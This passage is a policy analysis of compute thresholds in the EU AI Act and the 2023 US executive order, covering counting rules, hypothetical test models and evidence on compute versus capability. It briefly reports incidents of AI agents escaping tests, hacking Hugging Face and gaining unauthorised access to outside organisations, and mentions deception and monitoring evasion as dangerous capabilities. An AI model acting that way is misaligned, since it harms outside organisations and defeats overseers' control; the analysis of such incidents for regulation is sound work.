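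Lenhart and colleagues are more sceptical. They cite scholars who think that misinformation, bias and privacy violations arise in all GPAI models whatever their compute, and warn that developers may optimise their models to fall below the compute threshold. The first objection concerns the purpose of the upper tier, since a tier for the most capable models is a poor way to reduce ordinary harms however capability is measured. The second is reasonable, but designation weakens it, because a developer that gets the same capabilities with less compute can still end up in the tier.

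A bigger problem is that the definition is relative to the most advanced models, but the compute threshold is fixed. Heim and Koessler estimated that training compute was growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate the largest runs grow tenfold in about twenty months. A developer that trains a model with 2×10^25 operations in late 2026, roughly the scale of GPT-4, is presumed to have matched the most advanced models, which is hard to believe. The presumption should be easy to rebut, but Article 52 treats rebuttal as exceptional and requires an argument from the model's specific characteristics. If the same argument applied to most models above the threshold, rebuttal would no longer be exceptional, and the Commission would need to use its power to change the threshold.

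### How many models, and what happened in August 2026

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, estimates that training a model at the threshold of 10^25 operations costs tens of millions of euros, and says that a handful of companies were developing such models. Epoch AI counted 33 models over the same threshold by June 2025, and the total must be considerably higher by now. Some of these models may not be on the EU market.

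The duties for general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for a year. The Commission reported that during that year its AI Office received information from providers of the most advanced models and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them, and that most of the relevant providers signed the code of practice. Neither that account nor the Commission's announcement of enforcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), names a model in the systemic-risk tier or mentions a rebuttal or a designation.

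Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information and access to a model for testing, require a provider to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules for running evaluations and fine proceedings entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission still says it prefers dialogue. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

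A few days earlier, the EU had amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July. The amendment postponed the rules on high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not change the definitions in Article 3(63) to 3(65), Articles 51 and 52 or the Annex XIII criteria. Lawmakers could have raised the 10^25 threshold but kept it, although they did rewrite the definition of a "safety component".

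Two of its changes affect general-purpose models indirectly. The Commission can no longer give a code of practice general validity through a formal legal act, and instead publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. The AI Office also gained a wider role in supervising AI systems when the same company or corporate group makes both the system and the underlying model.

### Models that are not yet on the market

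The first serious dispute about these definitions concerns the exception for research. It arose from two incidents in the summer of 2026, the OpenAI hack of Hugging Face and a test in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 9 October, the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page.

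On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Lawyers who doubt that the Act applies can cite two exclusions besides the exception in Article 3(63). Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on AI models before their release onto the market, and Article 2(6) excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, says the Act regulates only models on the EU market. Both incidents happened during tests. On this reading, a company could lose control of a model in its laboratory and, however dangerous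 the model, have no obligations under the GPAI rules because it had not yet put the model on the market.

There are several replies, and they differ a good deal in strength.

One argument that duties can apply before release starts from the notification rule. A provider must notify the Commission once it learns that its model will meet the condition for systemic risk, which can happen during training or before it. The Commission describes the duty as applying to companies that know they are *developing* one of the most advanced models. If no duty could exist before release, this rule would make little sense. But a defender of the exemption can answer that lawmakers created one early duty, notification, and that the others begin only at release.

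The people who spoke to Bloomberg argued instead that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's guidelines support this argument by treating a model's life as beginning with its main training run. By the time a company releases a model, it must have assessed and reduced the risks over that whole life, and a break-out during testing is good evidence that it did not. This seems the Commission's best argument for a model that the company later released, but it does not apply to one that the company never releases.

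The Commission could also argue that the models were already on the market. Under Recital 97, the rules for models should not apply to purely internal use that is not essential to providing a product to others and does not affect people's rights. The Commission infers that other internal use can count as placing a model on the market. Stanciuc reports that the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had hit any organisations based in the EU, and the answer would matter to this argument.

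Finally, Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", but the argument that this includes an agent loose on the internet looks weak. The Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, and neither company intended its agent to hack anyone.

Whether the exemption applies depends largely on which models were tested. If a company had already released the model, testing it again was not activity before release, so the exemption does not apply. If the model was new and stayed in the laboratory, the text favours the companies. The 2023 US order avoided this problem by covering companies that merely intended to develop a covered model.

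The exemption can also be too narrow. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers who publish models alongside their papers, on sites such as GitHub or Hugging Face, may become liable under the Act. A doctoral student who uploads a modest model could then have legal duties that a large company avoids by not releasing a much stronger one.

### The four test models in both tiers

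Assume that each developer has put its model on the EU market.

| Model | GPAI model? | Systemic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| A: general agent, 6×10^25 operations | Yes | Yes, by presumption |
| B: distilled copy, 4×10^24 | Yes | Not by presumption; the Commission could designate it |
| C: weather forecaster, 2×10^26 | No | No |
| D: biological sequences, 3×10^23 | Probably not | No |

Model A is the simple case because it works in language and its training compute is six times the upper threshold. To rebut the classification, its developer would have to explain why a model that is among the world's best at finding software flaws presents no systemic risk. The developer's revenue of $10 billion does not affect the classification, but it sets the maximum fine at about $300 million.

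Model B is a GPAI model, and the 40-person firm that made it has the basic duties. It is not a modification of the larger model, because distillation produces a new set of weights. Its 4×10^24 operations are well under 10^25. Recital 111 also counts the generation of synthetic training data, so the operations used to generate B's training examples with the larger model may belong in the total, but they would have to exceed 6×10^24 to bring it above 10^25. Below that threshold, the firm would have to notify the Commission only if it decided that B matches the most advanced models, and B is slightly worse than the model it was distilled from. The Commission could still designate B as a model with systemic risk. B's benchmark scores would support designation, as would 10,000 business customers in the EU, but the Commission would first have to become aware of B.

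Model C shows the advantage of making systemic-risk models a subset of GPAI models. Its training compute is twenty times the upper threshold, but the presumption of systemic risk applies only to GPAI models, and a model that can only forecast the weather isn't one. The same training run would have exceeded the 10^26 threshold in the 2023 US order.

Model D's training compute is above 10^23, but it produces DNA and protein sequences, which the guidelines do not count as language. It could still qualify as a general-purpose model if it were unusually general. Otherwise it falls outside both tiers, however dangerous its designs might be. The criteria in Annex XIII mention biological sequences, but the Commission can apply them only to general-purpose models.

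## Compute thresholds: the 2023 US order and how operations are counted

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, calls it the first real-world example of a compute threshold. The order defined the models it covered by dangerous capability, but set a temporary threshold based on the number of operations until officials wrote better conditions. Officials never finished those conditions, so for almost fifteen months the temporary threshold determined who had to report.

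### The definition and its stand-in

The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) uses the term "dual-use foundation model" for a model that meets five conditions:

- its developer trained it on broad data
- the training generally used self-supervision, in which the data supply their own answers, as when a model predicts the next word of a text
- it has at least tens of billions of parameters (weights)
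- it is useful in a wide range of contexts
- it performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or someone could easily modify it to do so

The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. A model capable of such tasks meets the definition even if it has safeguards, such as refusing to explain how to make nerve gas.

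Anderljung and colleagues had proposed nearly the same definition three months before the order and conceded that it was too imprecise for a law. The order had the same problem, because companies had to report before they had a model to test.

The companies had to tell the government about their training plans and related security measures, who held the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. The government relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about the industries that national defence depends on. This is probably why the duties were limited to reporting.

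The order told the Secretary of Commerce to define the "technical conditions" for covered models and clusters and to update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, these thresholds applied:

| Covered item | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations |
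| A computing cluster | Theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in one data centre, with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second |

These thresholds applied to "any model", so the capability wording had no practical effect in the meantime. They also covered models outside the definition. For example, a model trained only on DNA sequences could hardly be a dual-use foundation model, because it was not trained on broad data, but its developer had to report it if its training used more than 10^23 operations.

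A separate clause told the Secretary to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that might be useful for hacking. The interim test covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations and on a cluster of the size in the table. A customer who reached that total by using a smaller cluster for longer would have met only the first condition.

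### Where the numbers came from

The order does not explain its choice of thresholds. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* comes closest to explaining 10^26. Several earlier proposals had called for a threshold of 10^26 or 10^27 operations, above every system already in use, and 10^26 was roughly five times the compute used to train GPT-4. Heim and Koessler likewise describe the thresholds as designed for future models. By July 2024, no company had officially reported a model above 10^26.

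There is a rationale for a threshold that covers no models when it takes effect. Heim and Koessler sorted models by their distance from the frontier, which in mid-2024 lay between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Models above that range mattered most because nobody had yet seen what they could do. Setting the threshold at the top of the range gave the government early notice of these models without requiring paperwork from other developers. The EU set its threshold at the bottom of the range, so it covered several existing models.

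The biological threshold is harder to justify. Specialised biological tools generally need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, which is a reason to set a lower threshold but not this particular one. Heim and Koessler were unsure that a compute threshold made sense for such tools, because the tools depend much more on data quality and researchers have published little on how their abilities grow with compute. They reported that one model was estimated to be above the threshold by mid-2024. The word "primarily" is also a problem, because a developer who mixed DNA sequences with an equal quantity of English text could argue that the 10^26 threshold applied instead, and an inspector would struggle to establish the proportions.

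The cluster threshold is consistent with the one for models. A cluster that performs 10^20 operations per second would take about eleven and a half days to reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations.

### The 2024 reporting rule and the revocation

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024. That September it proposed a permanent rule, published in the Federal Register as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The proposal kept the threshold of 10^26 operations for models and left biological models to a separate survey. For clusters, it raised the connection speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines share a data centre, so companies would no longer be able to avoid reporting by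 splitting a cluster between two buildings.

The Commerce Department had been told to replace the interim threshold, but its proposed rule mostly kept it. Companies would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months and had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and that 10^26 was above "all or virtually all models in use". The proposed rule repeated the capability definition, but the duty to notify depended on "any AI model training run" above the threshold.

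Comments closed on 11 October 2024. President Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to a note in the U.S. Code (*15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). A later order required agencies to review everything they had done under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

The threshold of 10^26 operations remained in use after the 2023 order ended. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports that the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule, also used it to identify the models it controlled, and California, New York and Illinois later put it into their statutes. The federal order of June 2026 instead uses a classified test of hacking ability.

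### What 10^26 operations means in chips and days

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula that works for any threshold:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the training time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and U the utilisation, which is the average share of that peak speed the chips achieve. Utilisation falls well short of 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

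Take 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common AI chip of the period. The Commission puts the peak speed of an H100 at 989 trillion operations per second and assumes 50% utilisation in its examples. The cluster then performs

20,000 × 9.89×10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 9.9×10^18 operations per second,

and needs about 10.1 million seconds, or 117 days, to reach 10^26. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, in *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, recommend assuming only 30% for large language models, though they are unsure of the best figure. That stretches the same run to 195 days.

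| H100 chips | 10^25 operations at 50% | 10^26 operations at 50% | 10^26 operations at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 12 days | 117 days | 195 days |
| 100,000 | 2.3 days | 23 days | 39 days |

The order's cluster threshold works out at about 101,000 of these chips.

The 117-day run uses 56 million chip-hours. Heim and Koessler assume a rental price of $1.80 per chip-hour, which they call rather optimistic. At that price, the run costs about $100 million. They estimate $70 million for 10^26 operations, which implies a utilisation of around 70%. These figures exclude staff and earlier experiments.

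A developer can also count the operations directly. For many language models, the Commission gives the approximation C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is the number of training operations, P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the model uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the weight takes about four more operations, for a total of about six. Training a model with a trillion weights would therefore reach 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

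The number of operations reported depends on how they are counted. Chips usually perform a multiplication and an addition as one combined step, and a company that counted each step once would report half as many operations as one that counted both. The US proposal counted a combined step as two operations. It also specified that the cluster's speed is measured "without sparsity", because chip makers sometimes advertise a higher speed that assumes the chip can skip many zeros.

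### Which operations count

Executive Order 14110 had no rules on which operations count toward the total, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds* found no agreed standard. Most published estimates cover only the final large training run. The Commission's guidelines have the most complete set of rules. The industry's own approach to counting is in the Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, which was published before the guidelines.

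| Question | European Commission, 2025 | US proposal, 2024 | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training | Counts | Counts as training | No explicit rule |
| Synthetic data | Counts unless the data are public | No rule | No rule |
| Training of a teacher model | Does not count | No rule | No rule |
| Merged models | All of them count | No rule | Count if trained further together |
| Abandoned runs | Do not count if only people learned from them | No rule | Do not count |
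| Lower-precision arithmetic | Counts in full | No distinction by precision | Counts in full |

The Commission generally expects providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including post-training. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run. They argue that the known relationship between compute and performance applies to that run, that fine-tuning adds little to the total, and that measuring compute again for every fine-tuned version would be very burdensome. They accept that post-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute would, but they would allow for this by setting a lower threshold. Their argument that fine-tuning adds little holds only while post-training stays small. If a developer used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for the main run, their method would miss half the total.

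The US proposal included reinforcement learning in its definition of training, but applied the threshold to a "training run". If a company used 8×10^25 operations in the main run and 5×10^25 in reinforcement learning a month later, only the total would exceed the threshold, and the proposal left it unclear whether the two stages counted as one run. California's vetoed SB 1047 addressed part of this problem by treating a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3×10^25 operations as a new covered model.

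**Synthetic data.** Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written. The Commission counts the operations used to generate this text, including text the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, all 100 count, because it had to generate them all to find the ten. Operations used to generate public synthetic data do not count, since it may be impossible to tell that data from other public text. A developer could therefore reduce its total by publishing the data.

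Distillation uses a larger model, the teacher, to train a smaller one, the student. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* found that policies typically count only the compute used to train the student, not the compute used to train the teacher or generate its outputs. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute budget.

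When one model is distilled from another, the Commission counts the compute used to train the student and, if the teacher's outputs are not public, the compute used to generate them. It leaves out the teacher's training. Counting that training would put every small model distilled from a very large one over the threshold, including one meant to run on a phone.

Counting the operations used to generate the teacher's outputs can be enough to put a model over a threshold, even without counting the teacher's training. Suppose Model B, the distilled copy, has 50 billion weights. By the formula above, its 4×10^24 operations correspond to about 13 trillion tokens. A teacher with a trillion weights uses about two operations per weight to generate a token, because it isn't adjusting its weights. If it generated a quarter of those tokens, that took about 6.7×10^24 operations, and Model B's total would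 pass the EU's threshold of 10^25. Model B's developer probably couldn't calculate this, since the teacher belongs to another company that may not disclose its size.

A developer can merge two trained models by averaging their weights. The Commission adds up the compute of both. The Forum does so only if the developer then trains the merged model further. It treats models that work side by side, such as a chatbot and its safety filter, as separate.

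Developers run many experiments that they never release. Neither the Commission nor the Forum counts the compute used in these experiments, on the view that they add to the developers' knowledge and not to the model itself. But if a developer starts the final training run from the weights of an abandoned one, the Commission counts the earlier run too.

Chips work faster at lower precision, meaning with shorter, less exact numbers. The Commission and the Forum count every operation equally regardless of precision, the Forum because it considers the number of operations the main driver of capability. The American texts cover both integer and floating-point operations, while the EU's AI Act mentions only floating-point operations. Heim and Koessler recommend the broader term in case training methods change.

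Estimates may also be rough. The Commission accepts a 30% margin of error, so a developer that honestly reports 8×10^24 operations may have used 1.04×10^25.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Despite these complications, Heim and Koessler consider compute the best available way to decide which models regulators should look at first. Developers know the figure early and can work it out cheaply. Outsiders can check it too, because a cloud provider knows how many chips a customer used and for how long without seeing the customer's data or design. Compute also tracks cost, and a firm that can spend $100 million on a training run can afford the cost of reporting it.

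They also argue that the measure is hard to evade. A developer could deliberately do badly on a test, but cutting compute produces a weaker model, which is less of a concern anyway. Cohere, which develops language models, warns in its policy paper *The Limits of Thresholds* that thresholds give developers an incentive to game them. The two positions are compatible. Using fewer operations does make a model less capable, but a developer can avoid that loss by moving operations into a category that doesn't count, so how well the measure resists evasion depends heavily on the counting rules.

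Heim and Koessler's support depends on a condition they also used to judge the EU's rules. They think crossing a threshold should bring light duties, such as notification and testing, but should not by itself determine which safeguards a developer needs. They compare this with American environmental rules, under which a certain concentration of a contaminant triggers a full risk assessment. A company may have to secure its weights from the start, but should be allowed to relax this precaution if tests show that the model is harmless.

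The 2023 order largely met this condition because it required little more than information. But it had no procedure for removing a harmless model from the reporting requirement, and under the 2024 proposal a company with nothing more to report would still have had to confirm that for seven quarters in a row.

### The four test models under the order

The order's definition and its compute thresholds probably lead to opposite classifications for all four test models, which are deliberately awkward cases. At least one model probably meets the definition but falls below the thresholds, and at least one does the reverse.

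Model A fits the definition well because it is a general agent and among the best in the world at finding software flaws. Its 6×10^25 operations are below the threshold, so its developer would not have had to report it. But a company with $10 billion in revenue might well have had to report its cluster, or its plans for a larger successor to the model.

Model B also fits the definition if it has tens of billions of weights, since it is nearly as capable as its teacher. But it was trained with only 4×10^24 operations, far below the order's threshold of 10^26. The teacher was trained with 3×10^26 operations, so the order would have covered it, but only if its developer was subject to US law.

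Model C, the weather forecaster, is narrow and harmless and does not fit the definition. But it used 2×10^26 operations, which is over the threshold for any model, so an American company that built it would have had to answer questions about weapons and deception. This would have been more a nuisance than a serious burden, which illustrates Heim and Koessler's argument for keeping the duties light.

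Model D was trained only on biological sequences and lacks the breadth that the definition requires. Its training used 3×10^23 operations, however, which puts it above the order's special threshold of 10^23. The order is the only instrument so far that clearly covers Model D, though nobody has officially explained the choice of threshold. Under the 2024 proposal, Model D would not have been covered until the separate survey.

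## How well training compute tracks capability

A compute threshold can identify dangerous models only if models trained with more operations are usually more capable. When the White House chose a threshold of 10^26 operations in 2023, no model had reached it, so nobody could check whether this was true at that level. Capable models now exist both above and below the threshold.

### How many models have crossed each line

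On 30 December 2024, Epoch AI's public database of large models listed around 20 trained with more than 10^25 operations and none with more than 10^26 (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*). By June 2025, Epoch counted 33 above 10^25. At that pace the number would grow about 2.7-fold in a year, though some of the increase may come from older models that Epoch added late.

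In February 2025, xAI's Grok 3 became the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations, about fifteen months after the White House chose that number. According to the Center for Data Innovation, Epoch projects roughly 30 notable models above that line by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so the count would about double every year.

It is too early to judge the 2030 figure, and the 2027 figure is also hard to judge. Only a handful of models were above 10^26 in early 2026. Reaching 30 by the start of 2027 would have taken about two more every month, which is possible given how often large developers release models. But the big companies generally keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to infer it from prices, chip supplies and other clues. Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026 suggests that these estimates were too high for at least one leading developer. Epoch's projection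 may therefore turn out too high because developers needed fewer operations than forecasters expected, which would not reassure lawmakers.

### Bigger runs and better methods

Suppose a training run uses C operations, and the developer's methods need only 1/E as many operations as an older method to get the same result. The model should then be about as capable as one trained with the older method on C × E operations. Researchers call C × E effective compute, but compute thresholds count only C.

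Grok 3 passed 10^26 operations in early 2025. If training compute (C) kept growing fourfold a year, the rate Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024, the largest run would now be a little above 10^27. Algorithmic efficiency (E) is harder to measure, but its effect on a fixed threshold can be calculated. If methods improve threefold a year, an ability that once took 10^26 operations takes 10^25 about 25 months later. If they improve tenfold a year, it takes twelve months to reach 10^25.

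The newest evidence on the speed of progress comes from the pretraining loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published for their own models in November and December 2026. Pretraining is the main training run. Researchers measure loss by giving the model text it has not seen and checking how much probability it assigned to each word that came next. The higher the probability, the lower the loss. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale.

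OpenAI reported the pretraining loss for 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same files from its codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures and found a bend in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the bend and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast.

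Either more operations or better methods could produce such a fall, and the loss figures alone don't separate the two. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a staff member at METR, the evaluation group that published the analysis, who thinks that a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from efficiency rather than more compute. If that is right, a compute threshold fixed in law is becoming outdated faster than it was when lawmakers chose it.

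### Reinforcement learning, long reasoning and distillation

Loss describes a model as it comes out of the main run. Reinforcement learning happens afterwards, and loss does not register it, as Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer. He set the loss of several models beside their scores on an index of general ability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, gives the figures:

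| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equal after their main training runs, yet o3 scores 22 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a better main run than o3, with a loss 0.026 lower, which is more than a year of progress at OpenAI's pace before 2026, but it scores 12 points lower.

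A law can count compute spent on post-training, as California's does, but operations spent on reinforcement learning are not equivalent to operations in the main training run. The regular relationship between scale and performance that justified thresholds comes from main runs. Two models with the same total compute can differ a good deal in ability, depending on how their developers divided it between the main run and post-training.

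Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's own index grew almost twice as fast in the last two years measured as in the two years before, with the change coming in April 2024. Growth in METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincided with the first reasoning models and a heavier emphasis on reinforcement learning. The timing doesn't prove that these caused the faster growth, though the o-series scores make it plausible.

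Reasoning models also weaken the link between training compute and capability. They write long intermediate work before they answer, and a user can have a model produce many answers and keep the best. A count of training operations leaves out this computation because it happens while people use the model. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that using 100 to 1,000 times more operations per answer usually reduces the training operations needed for the same capability by a factor of about 100. For mathematics and coding, they estimated that using 100,000 to a million times more per answer reduces them by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

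On these figures, a model trained with 10^24 operations could perform like one trained with 10^26 if someone paid up to a thousand times as much for each answer. A company serving millions of chatbot users couldn't afford that, but someone who needs one very good answer, such as a working attack on a particular server, perhaps could. The danger a model poses therefore depends partly on the customer's budget, which regulators can't measure before release.

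Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and related techniques can cut training compute by a factor of up to about ten. Even a well-known developer can stay below the American threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, noted that a 10^26 threshold would miss the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Yet US government tests found those models far more vulnerable than similar OpenAI and Anthropic models to hijacking, in which outsiders take control of a model, and jailbreaking, in which they get it to answer requests it would normally refuse.

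### What Anthropic disclosed on 4 December 2026

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that some took far fewer.

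At least one developer advanced the frontier in 2026 with models trained on fewer than 10^26 operations, which is strong evidence against drawing the line there. Those models were more capable than Grok 3, which was above the line in February 2025, yet the law puts them in a lower category.

McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He expects AI systems to do more of the research on algorithms, so capabilities could improve faster even if training runs hardly grow. He still considers compute essential to AI development, but he wants regulators to also look at what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. He acknowledges that publishing the information hurts Anthropic competitively, but he thinks the importance of the question now outweighs that.

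Kaplan's article appeared on the same day, in response to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, which runs from the first Claude in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to another Chinese report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model is clearly more capable than Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model Anthropic had released.

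Kaplan doubts that loss would make a good limit on its own. It misses reinforcement learning, and a company could change it by arranging its training or formatting the test differently. A cap on loss might also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers potentially more dangerous. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not the values. He favours using several measures together, including general ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic plans to share data on them with OpenAI and others.

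The disclosures leave out most of what a regulator would want. McCandlish did not name the models below the threshold or give a number of operations for any of them. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish later confirmed that the figure includes post-training, which California counts. It is less clear whether the figure includes the operations Anthropic used to generate synthetic training data, which the European Commission would count.

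Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, observed that "most" also leaves room for Mythos and Fable, the company's largest models, to be above 10^26. He had previously guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3×10^26 operations, and now thinks it used considerably fewer. He also guesses that methods new in 2026 cut the compute a model needs to about a third, so one that needed 3×10^26 operations before would need about 10^26 now. These are one commenter's estimates, but his revision shows how far off a careful outsider could be. Heim and Koessler's argument that outsiders can verify compute may hold for a regulator with the power to question cloud providers, but it did not hold for the public.

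If Nesov is right about the exceptions, the 10^26 threshold still covers Anthropic's most capable models and misses the others, which is a much milder failure. California's law would then also cover Anthropic as a company, since a single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer. The failure is worse for a company whose models are all just below the threshold.

### The Hugging Face hack

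McCandlish also pointed to the OpenAI agents' hack of Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, which he said was left outside regulation by reliance on the 10^26 line. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that weeks earlier OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from their tests.

The public evidence only partly supports McCandlish's explanation. According to Pho, California officials cited SB 53's reporting threshold, which has more to do with the seriousness of the incident than the size of the model. A company has to report an incident only if it involves a frontier model and is serious enough, so a hack could fail either condition or both. Outsiders can't tell whether this one involved a frontier model without knowing how many operations OpenAI used to train the models.

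He may have been drawing on the review that California published on 18 November, which the Governor announced with a reference to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Two of its recommendations are to expand incident reporting, which would help if the definition of an incident was at fault in the Hugging Face case, and to set baseline standards for all AI companies, which would help if the compute threshold was at fault. The state could sensibly want both changes even if the case required only one.

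Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, wrote that Epoch AI had already expected frontier models to be capable of an attack like the one on Hugging Face, based on expert assessments and tests of hacking ability. A regulator would have learned much less about this ability from the number of operations used to train the models.

### Sara Hooker's critique of 2024

Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in her July 2024 essay *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that people who set thresholds overestimate how well they can predict which capabilities will appear at which scale. She concluded that the thresholds governments had written were short-sighted and would probably fail to reduce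 risk. She also noted that many improvements are "completely ignored by compute thresholds since they don't contribute to training FLOP" (quoted by Pistillo and Villalobos).

At the time, no known model had crossed 10^26, so the disagreement was partly about future models. Later events have mostly supported her narrower point. The o1 and o3 models, released after her essay, made large gains that their main training runs do not explain, and the Claude models of 2026 advanced the frontier while staying below the threshold. California, New York and Illinois still adopted 10^26 after she wrote, although California addressed part of her objection by counting post-training compute.

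Scale still matters. Lorica describes pretraining loss as a measure that has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks have become obsolete, and says that improvements in it have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. The strongest argument against Hooker is therefore that better main training runs still lead to better models over several years. But they are a poor guide to how individual models rank, and a legal threshold has to classify individual models.

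### The replies from defenders of compute

Someone who accepts all this could still support a lower threshold, because a filter doesn't need to rank the leading models if it can separate them from the rest. By June 2025 the 33 models above 10^25 came from 12 developers, while thousands of firms adapt existing models or train small ones. Anthropic has proposed a 10^25 threshold since June 2026, and McCandlish expects it to affect his company more than most others. He thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so lowering the threshold would cover more Claude models, which implies that some now fall between 10^25 and 10^26.

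Lowering the compute threshold seems a good response for now, but it will work less well as training becomes more efficient, because capable models will eventually fall below the lower threshold too. If efficiency triples each year, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations delays this by about two years.

Pistillo and Villalobos take a different approach and argue that legislators can close many gaps by drafting. They examined techniques that raise ability or save training compute, and proposed a rule for each:

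| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Performance rises by about 2% once it uses 14.4% of the original compute | Count it when it exceeds 15% of the original |
| Reusing an existing model, including distillation | Saves up to about 10 times | Allow for the saving when counting |
| Model expansion: enlarging a trained model and training it further | Saves 20% to 76% | Allow for the saving when counting |
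| More operations per answer | 100 to 1,000 times more saves about 100 times in training | Take these operations into account |

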